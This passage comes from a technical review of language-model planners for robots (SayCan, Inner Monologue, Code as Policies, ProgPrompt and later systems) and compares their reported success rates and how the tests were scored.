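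For a spill, the real robot's steps were to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and finish. Without affordances or a list of skills, a language model may offer to vacuum the spill or call a cleaner.

### How did the robot estimate its chances?

The affordance for picking up an object came from a value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The value function predicts the total reward the system can expect from a given state. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the skill had succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the expected total equals the probability of success. If an attempt from some state succeeds 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

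The researchers trained a neural network to predict this value from a camera image, a possible movement and the skill's description. The method, called temporal-difference learning, compares successive predictions. Let Q(s, a) be the predicted value of making movement a in state s. After the movement, the robot is in a new state s′, and training pushes Q(s, a) towards:

R + γ × Q(s′, a*)

R is any reward received, a* is the next movement and γ is a discount on later rewards. The value of a state is the highest Q over the possible movements. A successful grasp raises the value of the movement just before it, then of the one before that, until the network can assign a high value to a state where the gripper is still some way from the object.

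In practice the values didn't behave like probabilities. They were about 0.2 when a grasp was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1. A value of 0.35 becomes (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5.

The value function also predicted success for a different controller than the one that moved the arm. It came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the robot picked up objects with separate policies that imitated human demonstrations, because those succeeded more often.

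The other skills had much simpler affordances:

- For going somewhere, the affordance fell with distance on a scale of 100 metres. The printed formula contains a misprint that makes it always 1, but the intended value for a place 5 metres away is presumably 0.95.
- For putting something down, it was always 1, because the language model could tell from the earlier steps whether the robot was holding anything.
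- For "done", it was always 0.1.

The program also ruled out skills that the robot had already completed, such as going to the table it was standing at. In the main tests, only the skill of picking up objects used a learned estimate based on what the robot could see.

Ahn and colleagues chose the value for "done" so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible. This value also means that the robot chooses "done" over a fully feasible skill only if the language model gives "done" about ten times the probability. In one task to bring two sodas, this kept the robot going when the language model alone might have stopped it after the first.

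### How well did it work?

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM-540B on 101 instructions, in a real kitchen and in a mock copy of it where they had trained the robot's skills. An earlier version, from April 2022, used FLAN (*Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update*, 2022).

The SayCan paper measured plan success and execution success separately. For plan success, three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, regardless of whether the robot managed to carry them out. For execution success, three people watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. Each success required at least two of the three votes.

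The instructions fall into seven families. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of instructions in brackets.

| Family and example | Mock kitchen, plan | Mock kitchen, execution | Real kitchen, plan | Real kitchen, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15): "Let go of the coke can" | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Abstract nouns (15): "Bring me a fruit" | 67 | 47 | 60 | 40 |
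| Abstract verbs (15): "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100 | 93 | 93 | 73 |
| Structured (15): "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93 | 87 | 93 | 47 |
| Embodiment (11): the same request from different starting points | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
| Crowd-sourced (15): "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87 | 87 | 73 | 60 |
| Long-horizon (15): throw away a spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 |
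| All (101) | 84 | 74 | 81 | 60 |

Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the plans but lowered execution by 14 points. The robot's physical skills were weaker than its planning there. The rates for the seven families imply slightly lower totals in the real kitchen, 79% for planning and 58% for execution, but the conclusion is the same.

Long tasks were hard in both kitchens. The robot completed 7 of the 15 (47%), and most failures happened because the language model ended the task early, for example after the robot had delivered one of two objects. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) gives 74% as SayCan's result on long-horizon tasks, but that is the rate for all 101 instructions, many of which need only a few steps.

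SayCan did worse on requests with abstract nouns than on those with abstract verbs, probably because it had to choose among 15 objects and 5 locations but only 6 verbs. The language model also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, and with indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances, or roughly 10 and 6 of the 16 failed plans in the mock kitchen.

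In a separate test, the researchers added skills for opening, closing and filling a drawer, along with a few exemplars, and ran 21 requests. Every plan was right, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, mainly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

### What did the affordances add?

To test whether the affordances mattered, Ahn and colleagues had SayCan ignore them and choose the skill with the highest language-model probability. In a second test, they let PaLM write a plan freely and matched each step to the skill closest in meaning, much as Huang and colleagues had done in VirtualHome. They report only plan success for these two versions.

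| Family | SayCan | No affordances | Free text mapped to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Structured | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Embodiment | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Crowd-sourced | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Long-horizon | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 84% | 67% | 74% |

Affordances made the biggest difference on the embodiment tasks, where correct plans fell from 7 of 11 to 2 of 11 without them. The sample is small, but the design would lead one to expect this result. For example, a user might ask for a coke can to be put on the far counter when the robot is near the user, at the table, or already at the counter with the can in its hand. The right first step depends on the robot's situation, which the instruction doesn't include.

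Elsewhere the gain was smaller. Ahn and colleagues claim in their introduction that grounding "nearly doubles the performance" of ungrounded versions, which doesn't fit these figures. The number of failed plans roughly halved, from 33 without affordances to 16 with them. The lead over mapped free text was 10 instructions out of 101, and chance could account for some of it.

The paper also tests two versions without a planning model. In one, the policy trained to imitate demonstrations received the whole instruction and completed none of the tasks. In the other, software replaced the instruction with the most similar of the policy's known commands. This worked for 60% of the single-skill requests and none of the others. The system therefore needed to break requests into steps, and only the language model could do that.

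### What was trained and what was only prompted?

PaLM was not trained on robots or on this kitchen, and it got all its task-specific information from the prompt. The complete system, however, needed a lot of robot training.

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Choice of steps | PaLM-540B, a base model, with 17 exemplars |
| Picking up objects | A policy trained to imitate demonstrations |
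| Affordance for picking up | A value function trained by reinforcement learning |
| Moving around | A conventional route planner that knew where the objects were |
| Putting objects down | Scripted movements |

People recorded 68,000 attempts for the demonstrations by steering ten robots with virtual-reality controllers over 11 months. Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful attempts that the robots had made on their own. The value function took about 100 hours to train in simulation, with 3,000 processors collecting attempts and another 3,000 computing the targets for the predictions.

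To "find a sponge", the robot went to coordinates the system already had, so these tests provide little evidence about whether SayCan could find an object in an unfamiliar room.

The exemplars mainly established the format, including when to stop. Ahn and colleagues measured this in a text-only simulator with 50 instructions. With no exemplars, the system planned 52% of the instructions correctly if it didn't have to finish with "done", but only 10% if it did. With "done" required, accuracy rose to 64% with one exemplar, 82% with four and 88% with all 17. Ahn and colleagues call the robot tests "zero-shot" because they did no extra training for the instructions, but the language model was working from what is usually called a few-shot prompt.

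A variant of SayCan added a chain of thought. The model first generated an explanation of what the user wanted, and the program then scored the skills with that explanation in the prompt. This produced correct plans for some requests with negation, such as one for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, but the paper shows only a few successful examples and gives no success rate.

### Where scoring every skill becomes a problem

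Scoring a fixed list is practical when the robot knows a few dozen skills. *CAPE* (2022), which compared another planner with SayCan in VirtualHome, reports more than 50,000 action-object pairs there and describes scoring them all at every step as intractable. *LLM-Planner* (2022) rebuilt SayCan for ALFRED, the simulated rooms on which ALFWorld is based, and gave it perfect knowledge of the objects and affordances to shorten the list. This version still called the language model 22 times per task, far more often than LLM-Planner, which generated plans as text.

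One way to save computation is to have the language model propose a few candidate skills and score only those, though the right skill has to be among them. A planner in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this, and it still combines a usefulness score from the language model with an estimate of whether the skill is feasible.

Recent surveys treat SayCan as an early and influential design with known limits. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) lists its high cost and the risk that its plans violate physical constraints. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), later planners added checks that a plan is logically valid and that the robot can physically make the movements.

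SayCan is also limited to combining skills the robot already has. Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of those skills the main bottleneck. The problem remains in newer systems in which models write robot programs. *RoboHarness* (2026) cites experiments in which such systems did worse as researchers removed ready-made functions designed by people.

### What happened when a skill failed?

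After each skill, SayCan added its description to the prompt, whether or not the skill had worked. If the robot failed to grasp a can, the prompt still contained "pick up the coke can", and the most probable next step was to bring it to the user. The affordances did little to prevent this, because those for moving and putting down didn't depend on whether the robot was holding anything. The robot could therefore go to the user with an empty gripper and still perform the handover.

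In July 2022, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, described a way to report such failures to the language model. Wenlong Huang was the first author of both this paper and the VirtualHome one. The system adds feedback to the prompt as text, so the model's next choice can depend on it. There were three kinds:

- **Success detection** reports whether the last skill worked.
- **Scene description** lists the objects in view or the parts of the task that are complete. The program adds it automatically.
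- **Human feedback** answers a question that the model has asked, such as which drink the user would prefer.

The exemplars show how to respond to the feedback. In one, the request is for a fruit, and the first step is to find an orange. The scene description then lists only an apple and a can of Red Bull, so the robot tries to pick up the apple instead. That attempt fails, so the robot tries again.

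Huang and colleagues built three versions of the system, with different models and sources of feedback.

| Setting | Language model | Success detection | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Simulator data | Simulator data |
| Real table | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Rules applied to an object detector's output | Object detector |
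| Kitchen | PaLM-540B | A trained image classifier | A person |

Only the kitchen version used a base model. The paper describes all its language models as pretrained and not fine-tuned, meaning that the researchers did no fine-tuning of their own, but OpenAI had already tuned InstructGPT with human feedback.

### How much did the feedback help?

A robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls on the simulated table in eight tasks, with random errors added to its camera images and movements. A version that received only a list of objects at the start had an average success rate of 38%. Reports of success or failure raised the average to 43%, and reports of which goals were complete raised it to 51%. On the task of putting blocks in bowls of the same colour, the three versions succeeded 56%, 70% and 82% of the time. The third version also wrote a thought before each action, so the last increase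 may not come entirely from the feedback.

On the real table, the robot had two tasks, finishing a stack of three blocks and sorting fruit from bottles. A version that looked at the table only once, before the first move, succeeded in 20% of its runs. Updating the list of objects after each move raised this to 45%, detecting whether a move had succeeded raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. The robot needed both kinds of feedback because some objects started out hidden behind others and some grasps failed. Each version had only ten runs per task, but a rise from 20% to 90% is too large to put down to luck.

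In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues compared SayCan with two versions that added feedback. They used eight instructions, such as throwing away the soda on the table, and about 120 runs. In many runs, a person deliberately made a skill fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success detection | With success detection and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interference** | | | |
| Picking things up | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
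| Moving and picking up | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| **With interference** | | | |
| Picking things up | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving and picking up | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All runs** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The total success rate doubled, but the size of that gain depends on how often people interfered. Judging by the percentages, each group seems to contain 4 to 12 runs, and SayCan's 30.8% fits 12 successes in 39. If so, SayCan succeeded in about 61% of the runs without interference and 5% of those with it. With both kinds of feedback, the rates were about 83% and 44%. The interference was a fair test of recovery, but SayCan was almost certain to score low on it because it had no explicit way to retry a step. The runs without interference are closer to ordinary use, and the improvement there comes from only a few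 extra successes.

In the best version, a person also typed in the objects that the robot's camera could see. Huang and colleagues tested whether software could do this instead, using two object detectors on ten recorded runs. The more accurate one, ViLD, was right 88.9% of the time but missed 28% of the objects. A fully automatic version would probably have scored somewhat lower.

Feedback also created new kinds of error. A false report of failure from the success detector makes the robot repeat a completed step, and a false report of success makes it carry on without the object. The language model also sometimes chose an object that wasn't there, despite the feedback.

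Huang and colleagues presented the system's questions to people only as a case study, without success rates. In their examples, the system switched tasks when a person changed their mind, followed a new instruction in Chinese and looked for a lighter block after hearing that the purple one was too heavy. None of the exemplars covered these situations, and the researchers report that this behaviour was inconsistent.

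Inner Monologue's feedback could show that a grasp had failed, but usually not why. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* distinguishes between reporting that the robot didn't grasp an object and finding that its arm stopped 6 centimetres too high because the software had misjudged the object's centre. A planner told only that the grasp failed can try again or choose something else. Correcting the height means changing the skill itself, which neither SayCan nor Inner Monologue could do.

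## How did Code as Policies turn instructions into robot programs?

Code as Policies prompts a language model to write a short Python program for each instruction, and the robot runs that program. SayCan could only choose among skills the robot already had, so a request to move a can slightly to the right would have needed a skill for that exact movement. With code, the robot can grasp the can, read the gripper's position, add 10 centimetres to one coordinate and release the can there. Liang and colleagues use the term "language model program" for any program that a language model writes and a system executes. Unless they say otherwise, their results come from the base model code-davinci-002 at temperature 0.

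### A prompt made of code

The prompt is written in Python. It usually starts with import statements, which Liang and colleagues call hints because they show the model which functions it can call. Some of these functions handle perception, such as returning an object's position, and others control the robot. The exemplars come next, followed by the new instruction as a comment, and the model writes its code below that comment.

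The example below is adapted from one of theirs, with different function names. The model writes only the last three lines.

```
from robot_tools import position, place

# put the gray block in the gray bowl
place("gray block", "gray bowl")

# move the purple bowl to the left
target = position("purple bowl") + [-0.3, 0]
place("purple bowl", target)

# keep moving the red block 5 cm right until it passes the blue bowl
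while position("red block")[0] <= position("blue bowl")[0]:
    target = position("red block") + [0.05, 0]
    place("red block", target)
```

This program contains a feedback loop, because it measures both positions again on every pass. Suppose the block starts 10 centimetres from the left edge of the table and the bowl is at 22 centimetres. The robot moves the block to 15, 20 and then 25 centimetres. The condition is then false, so the loop ends. If the gripper drops the block a little short, the next pass starts from where the block landed.

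Neither exemplar contains a loop, and neither did the original prompt. The model had learned about loops in pretraining. It could also turn vague words into numbers. An exemplar in the original prompt moves a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3, and when told to move a block "a bit to the right", the model wrote 0.1.

The robot's own functions weren't in the training data, so the model depended heavily on their names to infer what they did. For example, it correctly assumed that a function whose name ends in "bbox_xyxy" returns two corners of the box around an object. Liang and colleagues also found that bugs in the prompt's example programs made the new programs unreliable.

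The separate prompt for identifying objects can also handle descriptions that require knowledge of language instead of calculation. For "sea-colored block", the model writes "blue block" as the return value. If the main program calls this prompt inside a loop, the software queries the model again on every pass.

The software can also keep earlier instructions and their code in the prompt, so a later instruction such as "undo that" can refer to them.

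### Checking and running the program

Before running a program, the software checks that it contains none of the following:

- import statements
- special variables, whose names begin with two underscores
- calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code

The software then runs the program by passing it to Python's `exec` function along with two dictionaries. One contains the functions the program may call, and the other starts empty and collects the variables and functions the program creates. If the program is supposed to return a value, the software reads it from the second dictionary.

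This check offers limited protection. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the check wouldn't block Python's built-in `open` function, which can overwrite files, or a loop that never ends. It also doesn't test how the robot will move, so a program that swings the arm into a person could pass.

### Writing the missing functions

A program can call a function that doesn't exist yet, and the model can write that function afterwards. Liang and colleagues call this hierarchical code generation. Suppose the instruction is to find the blocks larger than a certain area:

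1. The model writes a program that calls a function for selecting objects above a given area. Nobody has written this function.
2. The software parses the program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and finds the call to the missing function.
3. Using a prompt made for writing functions, the model writes the missing one. It goes through the objects and calls another missing function, which should return the area of an object.
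4. The software finds that call too, and the model writes the second function. It multiplies the width of the box around the object by its height, (x₂ − x₁) × (y₂ − y₁).
5. The corner coordinates come from a function the robot already has. Nothing is missing any more, so the program can run.

The process is depth-first, meaning the software obtains everything a new function needs before moving on to the next missing function in the original program. The person writing the exemplars can therefore leave out details and call functions that don't exist. However, the software doesn't check whether a missing function can be implemented. If the function needed a sensor the robot lacks, the model would presumably write some code anyway.

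### Did hierarchical generation produce better code?

Liang and colleagues built RoboCodeGen, a benchmark of 37 functions for the model to write. For example, one function finds the closest point in a set, and another checks whether a box lies inside a second box. Human-written unit tests run each function on known inputs and check the results. The function headers contain no explanations, so the model has to work from the names.

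When code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model Liang and colleagues tested, wrote each solution in one piece ("flat generation"), 81% of the functions passed. With hierarchical generation, 95% passed. The pass rate rose from 68% to 84% for an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, but only from 54% to 57% for a smaller Codex model. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly good at coding before hierarchical generation helps.

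The gain for code-davinci-002 is five problems, from 30 to 35. The benchmark also suits the method because it is designed to allow solutions to call functions that don't exist yet.

HumanEval is a more independent test. *LNE-Blocking* (2025) describes it as 164 programming problems that OpenAI released, all handwritten to keep them out of models' training data. Liang and colleagues report that hierarchical generation raised the share solved from 34.9% to 39.8% with one sample at temperature 0.8, and from 45.7% to 53.0% at temperature 0. But the model had two exemplars for hierarchical generation and none for the flat version. Their appendix adds a flat version with two exemplars:

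| Method | One sample, temperature 0.8 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no exemplars | 34.9% | 45.7% |
| Flat, two exemplars | 36.6% | 50.6% |
| Hierarchical, two exemplars | 39.8% | 53.0% |

At temperature 0, the exemplars account for 4.9 of the 7.3 points gained. Writing extra functions can't explain all of the other 2.4 points, because only 6.5% of the problems, about 11, led to hierarchical generation. The hierarchical method solved 56% of those problems and the flat versions solved 44%, which adds about 0.8 points on the whole benchmark. The remaining 1.6 points or so may be due to chance or to the slightly different exemplars.

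HumanEval is now too dated to compare leading models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists HumanEval+, a version with more tests, among the benchmarks that are now useful only for comparison with earlier work. The problems have been public since 2021, so they may have been in newer models' training data. The review reports a top score of 97% even on SWE-bench Verified, a much harder set of 500 tasks from real software projects.

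### Blocks and bowls on a simulated table

Code had a clearer advantage in spatial reasoning. Liang and colleagues wrote 51 questions about the positions of blocks and bowls. Some asked for an object, such as the block closest to the blue bowl, and others for coordinates, such as three points along a line between two bowls. Direct answers were right 35% of the time, chain-of-thought answers 58% and code 98%. Chain of thought failed on exact calculations with several steps, and PAL's interpreter also helped with calculations of this kind.

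Code as Policies then tested whole tasks with a simulated robot arm, using 14 kinds of instruction divided into two families. The "long-horizon" tasks included stacking all the blocks and putting them in bowls of matching colours. The "spatial-geometric" tasks, such as moving the second block from the left or arranging the blocks in a diagonal line, depended on positions. Each task had 50 trials, with different objects and starting positions.

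Code as Policies compares its method with two others. The first is CLIPort, a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations by people or scripts, in this case 30,000 of them. The second is a language model that was given examples and wrote its plans in ordinary language. The table gives success rates in per cent. "New details" are colours, directions and other specifics that appear in neither the prompts nor CLIPort's training.

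| Instructions | Task family | CLIPort | Natural-language planner | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Long-horizon | 78.80 | 86.40 | 97.20 |
| Familiar | Spatial-geometric | 97.33 | not tested | 89.30 |
| Familiar, with new details | Long-horizon | 36.80 | 88.00 | 97.60 |
| Familiar, with new details | Spatial-geometric | 0.00 | not tested | 73.33 |
| New, with new details | Long-horizon | 0.00 | 64.00 | 80.00 |
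| New, with new details | Spatial-geometric | 0.01 | not tested | 62.00 |

The 0.01 in the last row is probably a fraction that should have been a percentage. The detailed results give 1.3%, or 2 successes in 150 trials. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

CLIPort did better on familiar spatial tasks, but it can't detect when a task is finished, so the simulator stopped it as soon as it succeeded. When it instead carried out 10 actions every time, its success rate fell from 97.33% to 57.3%. The lower figure may understate CLIPort's ability, since it could complete a task and then spoil the result with further moves.

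CLIPort failed almost completely when both the instructions and the details were new, while Code as Policies still succeeded most of the time. Part of this advantage probably comes from the language model having learned words such as "diagonal" and "farthest" in pretraining. Code as Policies also received the names and positions of the objects from the simulator, whereas CLIPort had to work from images. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from writing code.

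Liang and colleagues left the natural-language planner out of the spatial tasks because they considered it unsuited to exact positions. On the other tasks, the planner scored 10 to 16 points lower than Code as Policies overall, but it was better at putting blocks in bowls of a different colour, succeeding 92% of the time against 60%. On the new spatial tasks, Code as Policies succeeded 90% of the time at arranging blocks in a line but only 38% of the time at placing a block a given distance from a bowl.

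### On real robots

Liang and colleagues also ran the system on real robots but gave no success rates, explaining that open-ended tasks are hard to evaluate and that there were no comparable systems to test against. Their examples show tasks the system completed at least once.

One robot arm drew on a whiteboard, following instructions that included drawing a 5-centimetre hexagon, adding a line that cuts it in half and making both bigger. Another arm moved objects on a table and answered questions about them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen had to go round a bar stool in a square until it saw a banana. The robot could use variables as short-term memory, for example to store an earlier position and return to it.

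Many failures on the real robots came from object detectors. One detector found blocks more reliably when the program called them "square" instead of "block", so the researchers had to adapt the wording of the program's requests to the detector.

In simulation, the model also wrote simple controllers that react continuously to measurements. One balances a pole on a moving cart. If θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ is the speed at which the angle changes, the program computes:

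u = kₚ × θ + k_d × θ̇

The cart moves left if u is negative and right otherwise, which brings it back under the falling pole. The model set both constants, kₚ and k_d, to 1, which works only if the pole starts nearly upright. A harder control task might need different constants, and the system had no way to adjust them after seeing the result.

### What the system couldn't do

The programs can use only the perception and control functions available to them. Liang and colleagues point out that no vision model at the time could tell whether a robot's path was "bumpy", so the system couldn't correct a bumpy path. They could also describe only a few adjustable settings before the prompt became too crowded.

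Code as Policies struggled with commands that were much longer or more complex than the exemplars, or that were given at a different level of detail. For example, it would have difficulty with an instruction to build a house from the blocks, because none of the exemplars involve complex three-dimensional structures.

The system also assumes that every instruction is feasible. SayCan estimated whether the next skill would work, but Code as Policies doesn't, and Liang and colleagues say they can't tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

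### ProgPrompt's assertions

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method in the same month. Its prompt imports the robot's actions, lists the objects in the room and gives up to three complete example programs. The model then writes a program for a new task, such as microwaving salmon.

The programs differ mainly in how they handle feedback. A ProgPrompt program can include an assertion, a condition that must be true before an action, along with a step to take if it isn't. For example, before the robot puts salmon in the microwave, the program checks that the door is open and has the robot open it if necessary. In VirtualHome, the simulated house that Huang and colleagues had used, the software checked each assertion by giving the language model a description of the relevant objects and asking whether the condition was true.

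Singh and colleagues tested ten household tasks, with five runs each. A run succeeded only if it met every goal condition.

| Prompt and model | Success rate | Share of actions that could be executed |
|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, Codex | 40% | 90% |
| ProgPrompt, "GPT3" | 34% | 84% |
| ProgPrompt, davinci | 22% | 60% |
| ProgPrompt without comments or assertions, "GPT3" | 18% | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues' method, "GPT3" | 0% | 45% |

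Comments and assertions together nearly doubled the success rate with "GPT3". The scoring was strict, so a robot could fail for doing something extra after completing a task. But some failures were real. For instance, the robot never succeeded at washing a plate, although almost all of its actions could be executed.

Singh and colleagues don't say which version of "GPT3" they used. They call it a base model, but it could take three example programs, while davinci had room for only two. They may have used text-davinci-002, which was instruction-tuned and had about twice davinci's input limit.

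Singh and colleagues also tried ProgPrompt on a real robot arm, without assertions and with a single function for putting one object on or in another. It succeeded in seven of nine runs. One failure was a gripper error, and in the other the model mistook a soup can for a bottle. They present these runs as a demonstration rather than a measurement.

### How much did people's functions help?

Stacking blocks is fairly easy to program if someone has already written a reliable function for picking up one object and placing it on another. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such functions contribute by giving 12 recent models seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube or passing an object from one arm to the other. All 12 had further training after pretraining.

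In the easiest version, the models could call high-level functions and received exact object positions. In the hardest, they had to combine basic functions, such as one that finds an object in an image and one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Success rates fell as the researchers removed the high-level functions, so the strong results of earlier systems depended partly on human programming.

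Given only basic functions and one attempt, none of the models matched human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The experts, however, could test and debug their programs first.

Letting the models see error messages and printed output and then write more code improved most of their results. Adding camera images directly gave worse results than text feedback alone, but having a second model describe in words what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues combined these descriptions with a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs at each step. The system used only basic functions and did about as well as or better than the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks. However, its library came from successful programs for the same seven tasks, so this didn't test it on unfamiliar problems.

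Fu and colleagues also compared the system with vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and instructions directly into movements. They used 30 tasks from a benchmark that changes either the objects' positions or the instruction. When the instruction changed, the code-writing system succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, while π0.5, the best of the trained models, succeeded at most 1% of the time. When objects swapped places, the code-writing system succeeded 12% to 26% of the time and π0.5 17% to 38%. As in the CLIPort comparison, the code-writing system did better with new instructions, but its success rates were low.

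### From one program to repeated decisions

Newer systems usually let the model revise its program or choose another action based on the result. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAHLIA, a system from 2025, used camera and depth data to replan, while another system, Reliable Code-as-Policies, added symbolic verification.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, measured how much it helps to make a new decision after each movement. In their system, one AI agent writes functions for complete movements, such as picking up an object, moving it and letting go. A second agent chooses one, sees the result and chooses again. They compared this with a single program, written in advance, that used the same functions. On five simulated tasks, two leading models succeeded 56% of the time when they decided after each movement, compared with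 24% using the single program.

Each figure comes from only 50 runs, and one task, swapping blocks, accounts for half of the difference. Several of the researchers work for a robotics company, Hexafuture. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because a program written in advance can respond only to problems that its code covers.

Each model call takes time, so Ge and colleagues reduced the number of calls by letting ordinary code carry out each complete movement. Three of their four models finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster this way than when they chose each hand position separately.

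In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues also removed the object detectors that Code as Policies relied on, so the model has to locate objects in camera images itself and work out where to grasp them. It can run a program, look at the result and write another. Across 25 simulated tasks, success rates for nine combinations of model and software ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. The best was GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, which solved 22 of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Each task used only one fixed scene, so the scores don't measure how well a program would work with the objects arranged differently.

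The remaining failures often involved poor alignment or dropped objects. In some runs, the robot made the movements it was given but did not complete the task, and some models misjudged whether they had finished.

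## What did the success figures measure?

PAL, ReAct and SayCan all reported success rates between 71% and 74%, but the rates measure different things. PAL's is the share of word problems for which it got the right final number. ReAct's is the share of text games it won with the best of six sets of prompts. SayCan's is the share of requests that at least two of three people judged the robot to have carried out. MRKL is not in the table because AI21 published no end-to-end test of it.

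| Design and test | What counted as success | Judge | Test items | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, GSM8K | Right final number | Software | 1,319 questions | 72.0% | Chain of thought, 65.6% |
| IRCoT, HotpotQA | Words shared with the reference answer (F1) | Software | 500 questions | 60.7 | A single search, 53.6 |
| ReAct, HotpotQA | Exact match | Software | 500 questions in the released code | 27.4% | Chain of thought, 29.4% |
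| ReAct, ALFWorld | Goal reached in the game | Game software | 134 games | 71% (best run) | No thoughts, 45% (best run) |
| ReAct, WebShop | Purchase that meets every condition | Reward formula | 500 instructions | 40.0% | No thoughts, 30.1% |
| SayCan, plans | Steps that would fulfil the request | Two of three people | 101 instructions | 84% | Free text mapped to skills, 74% |
| SayCan, execution | Robot did the task | Two of three people | 101 instructions | 74% | No language model planner, 9% |
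| Code as Policies, new spatial tasks | Objects in the requested places | Simulator | 150 trials | 62.0% | CLIPort, 1.3% |

The scoring rule alone can change a result by more than ten points. On HotpotQA, IRCoT's answers score 60.7 on F1 but 49.3% on exact match, which rejects even a correct answer if it is worded differently. Comparing IRCoT's F1 with ReAct's exact-match score of 27.4% would therefore exaggerate the gap. Human raters can be more flexible than either rule. Ahn and colleagues asked raters whether a plan could achieve the instruction, so a robot told to bring a sponge and throw away a can could do the two tasks in either order.

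The precision of a score also depends on the number of test items. PAL's score, from 1,319 questions, has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. SayCan's execution rate comes from only 101 instructions, so its margin is about 9 points, and a repeat with new instructions could plausibly give 66% or 82%.

A system's lead depended on what it was compared with. SayCan's execution success rate was 65 points above that of the better version without a language model, which could handle only single-skill requests, but its planning success rate was only 10 points above that of a version that mapped PaLM's free text to skills. Code as Policies led CLIPort by about 60 points on new spatial tasks, but it was given object positions that CLIPort had to work out from images. A low success rate can also be more impressive than a high one if the task is hard. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of WebShop tasks,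 about 10 points more than the same model without written thoughts, and human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

### Could the models have answered without tools?

Testing a model without tools makes sense for questions, because the model may already know the answer or be able to calculate it. It makes no sense in a kitchen or a text game, where tasks such as moving a can require action. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) ran 342 experiments to compare prompted tool use with good prompts that use no tools.

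The researchers tested Flan-UL2-20B, Flan-PaLM-62B, Flan-PaLM-540B and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They gave the models Google Search for two sets of factual questions, MuSiQue and StrategyQA, and a calculator for two sets that need arithmetic, GSM8K and DROP. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts. DROP has questions about a paragraph, and the researchers used only those with numerical answers.

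The study covers five ways of using tools:

- **Self-Ask** searches for the answer to each sub-question.
- **Inline** has the model write a tool's name and input in brackets in the middle of its reasoning, and the software inserts the result.
- **Interleaving** is another name for IRCoT's method, which searches with each sentence of reasoning.
- **Check & Fix** uses the tool to check each step after the model has written it, and the model rewrites any step that fails.
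- **RARR** starts from a finished answer. The model writes questions about its claims, the software searches for evidence, and the model edits claims that the evidence contradicts.

The researchers also tried versions of Self-Ask and Inline in which the model shortens each search result before using it. They did not test ReAct or a Python interpreter.

The three baselines for the tool-use methods were ordinary chain of thought and the Self-Ask and Inline prompts with the tools switched off, so that the model had to imitate the tool. For example, one GSM8K question says that 240 boys make up 40% of a school and asks for the number of girls. With Inline, the model writes a request to divide 240 by 40, and the calculator returns 6. In the Inline baseline, the model writes both the request and the 6.

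Jacovi and colleagues wrote 184 new exemplars because models may have seen the well-known ones in training. They tested each method with three, five and seven exemplars, on 250 questions for GPT-3 and 500 for the other models, except on StrategyQA, which has only 229. Each cell of the table shows the best no-tool method's average over the three prompts, followed by the best tool method's average. Scores are F1 for MuSiQue and DROP, and accuracy for the others.

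| Model | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 29.2 / 34.3 | 75.0 / 72.2 | 58.4 / 58.7 | 61.1 / 56.0 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 33.4 / 35.7 | 82.1 / 80.6 | 71.2 / 69.7 | 75.9 / 75.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 23.8 / 26.0 | 78.5 / 77.1 | 48.2 / 48.3 | 62.8 / 59.6 |
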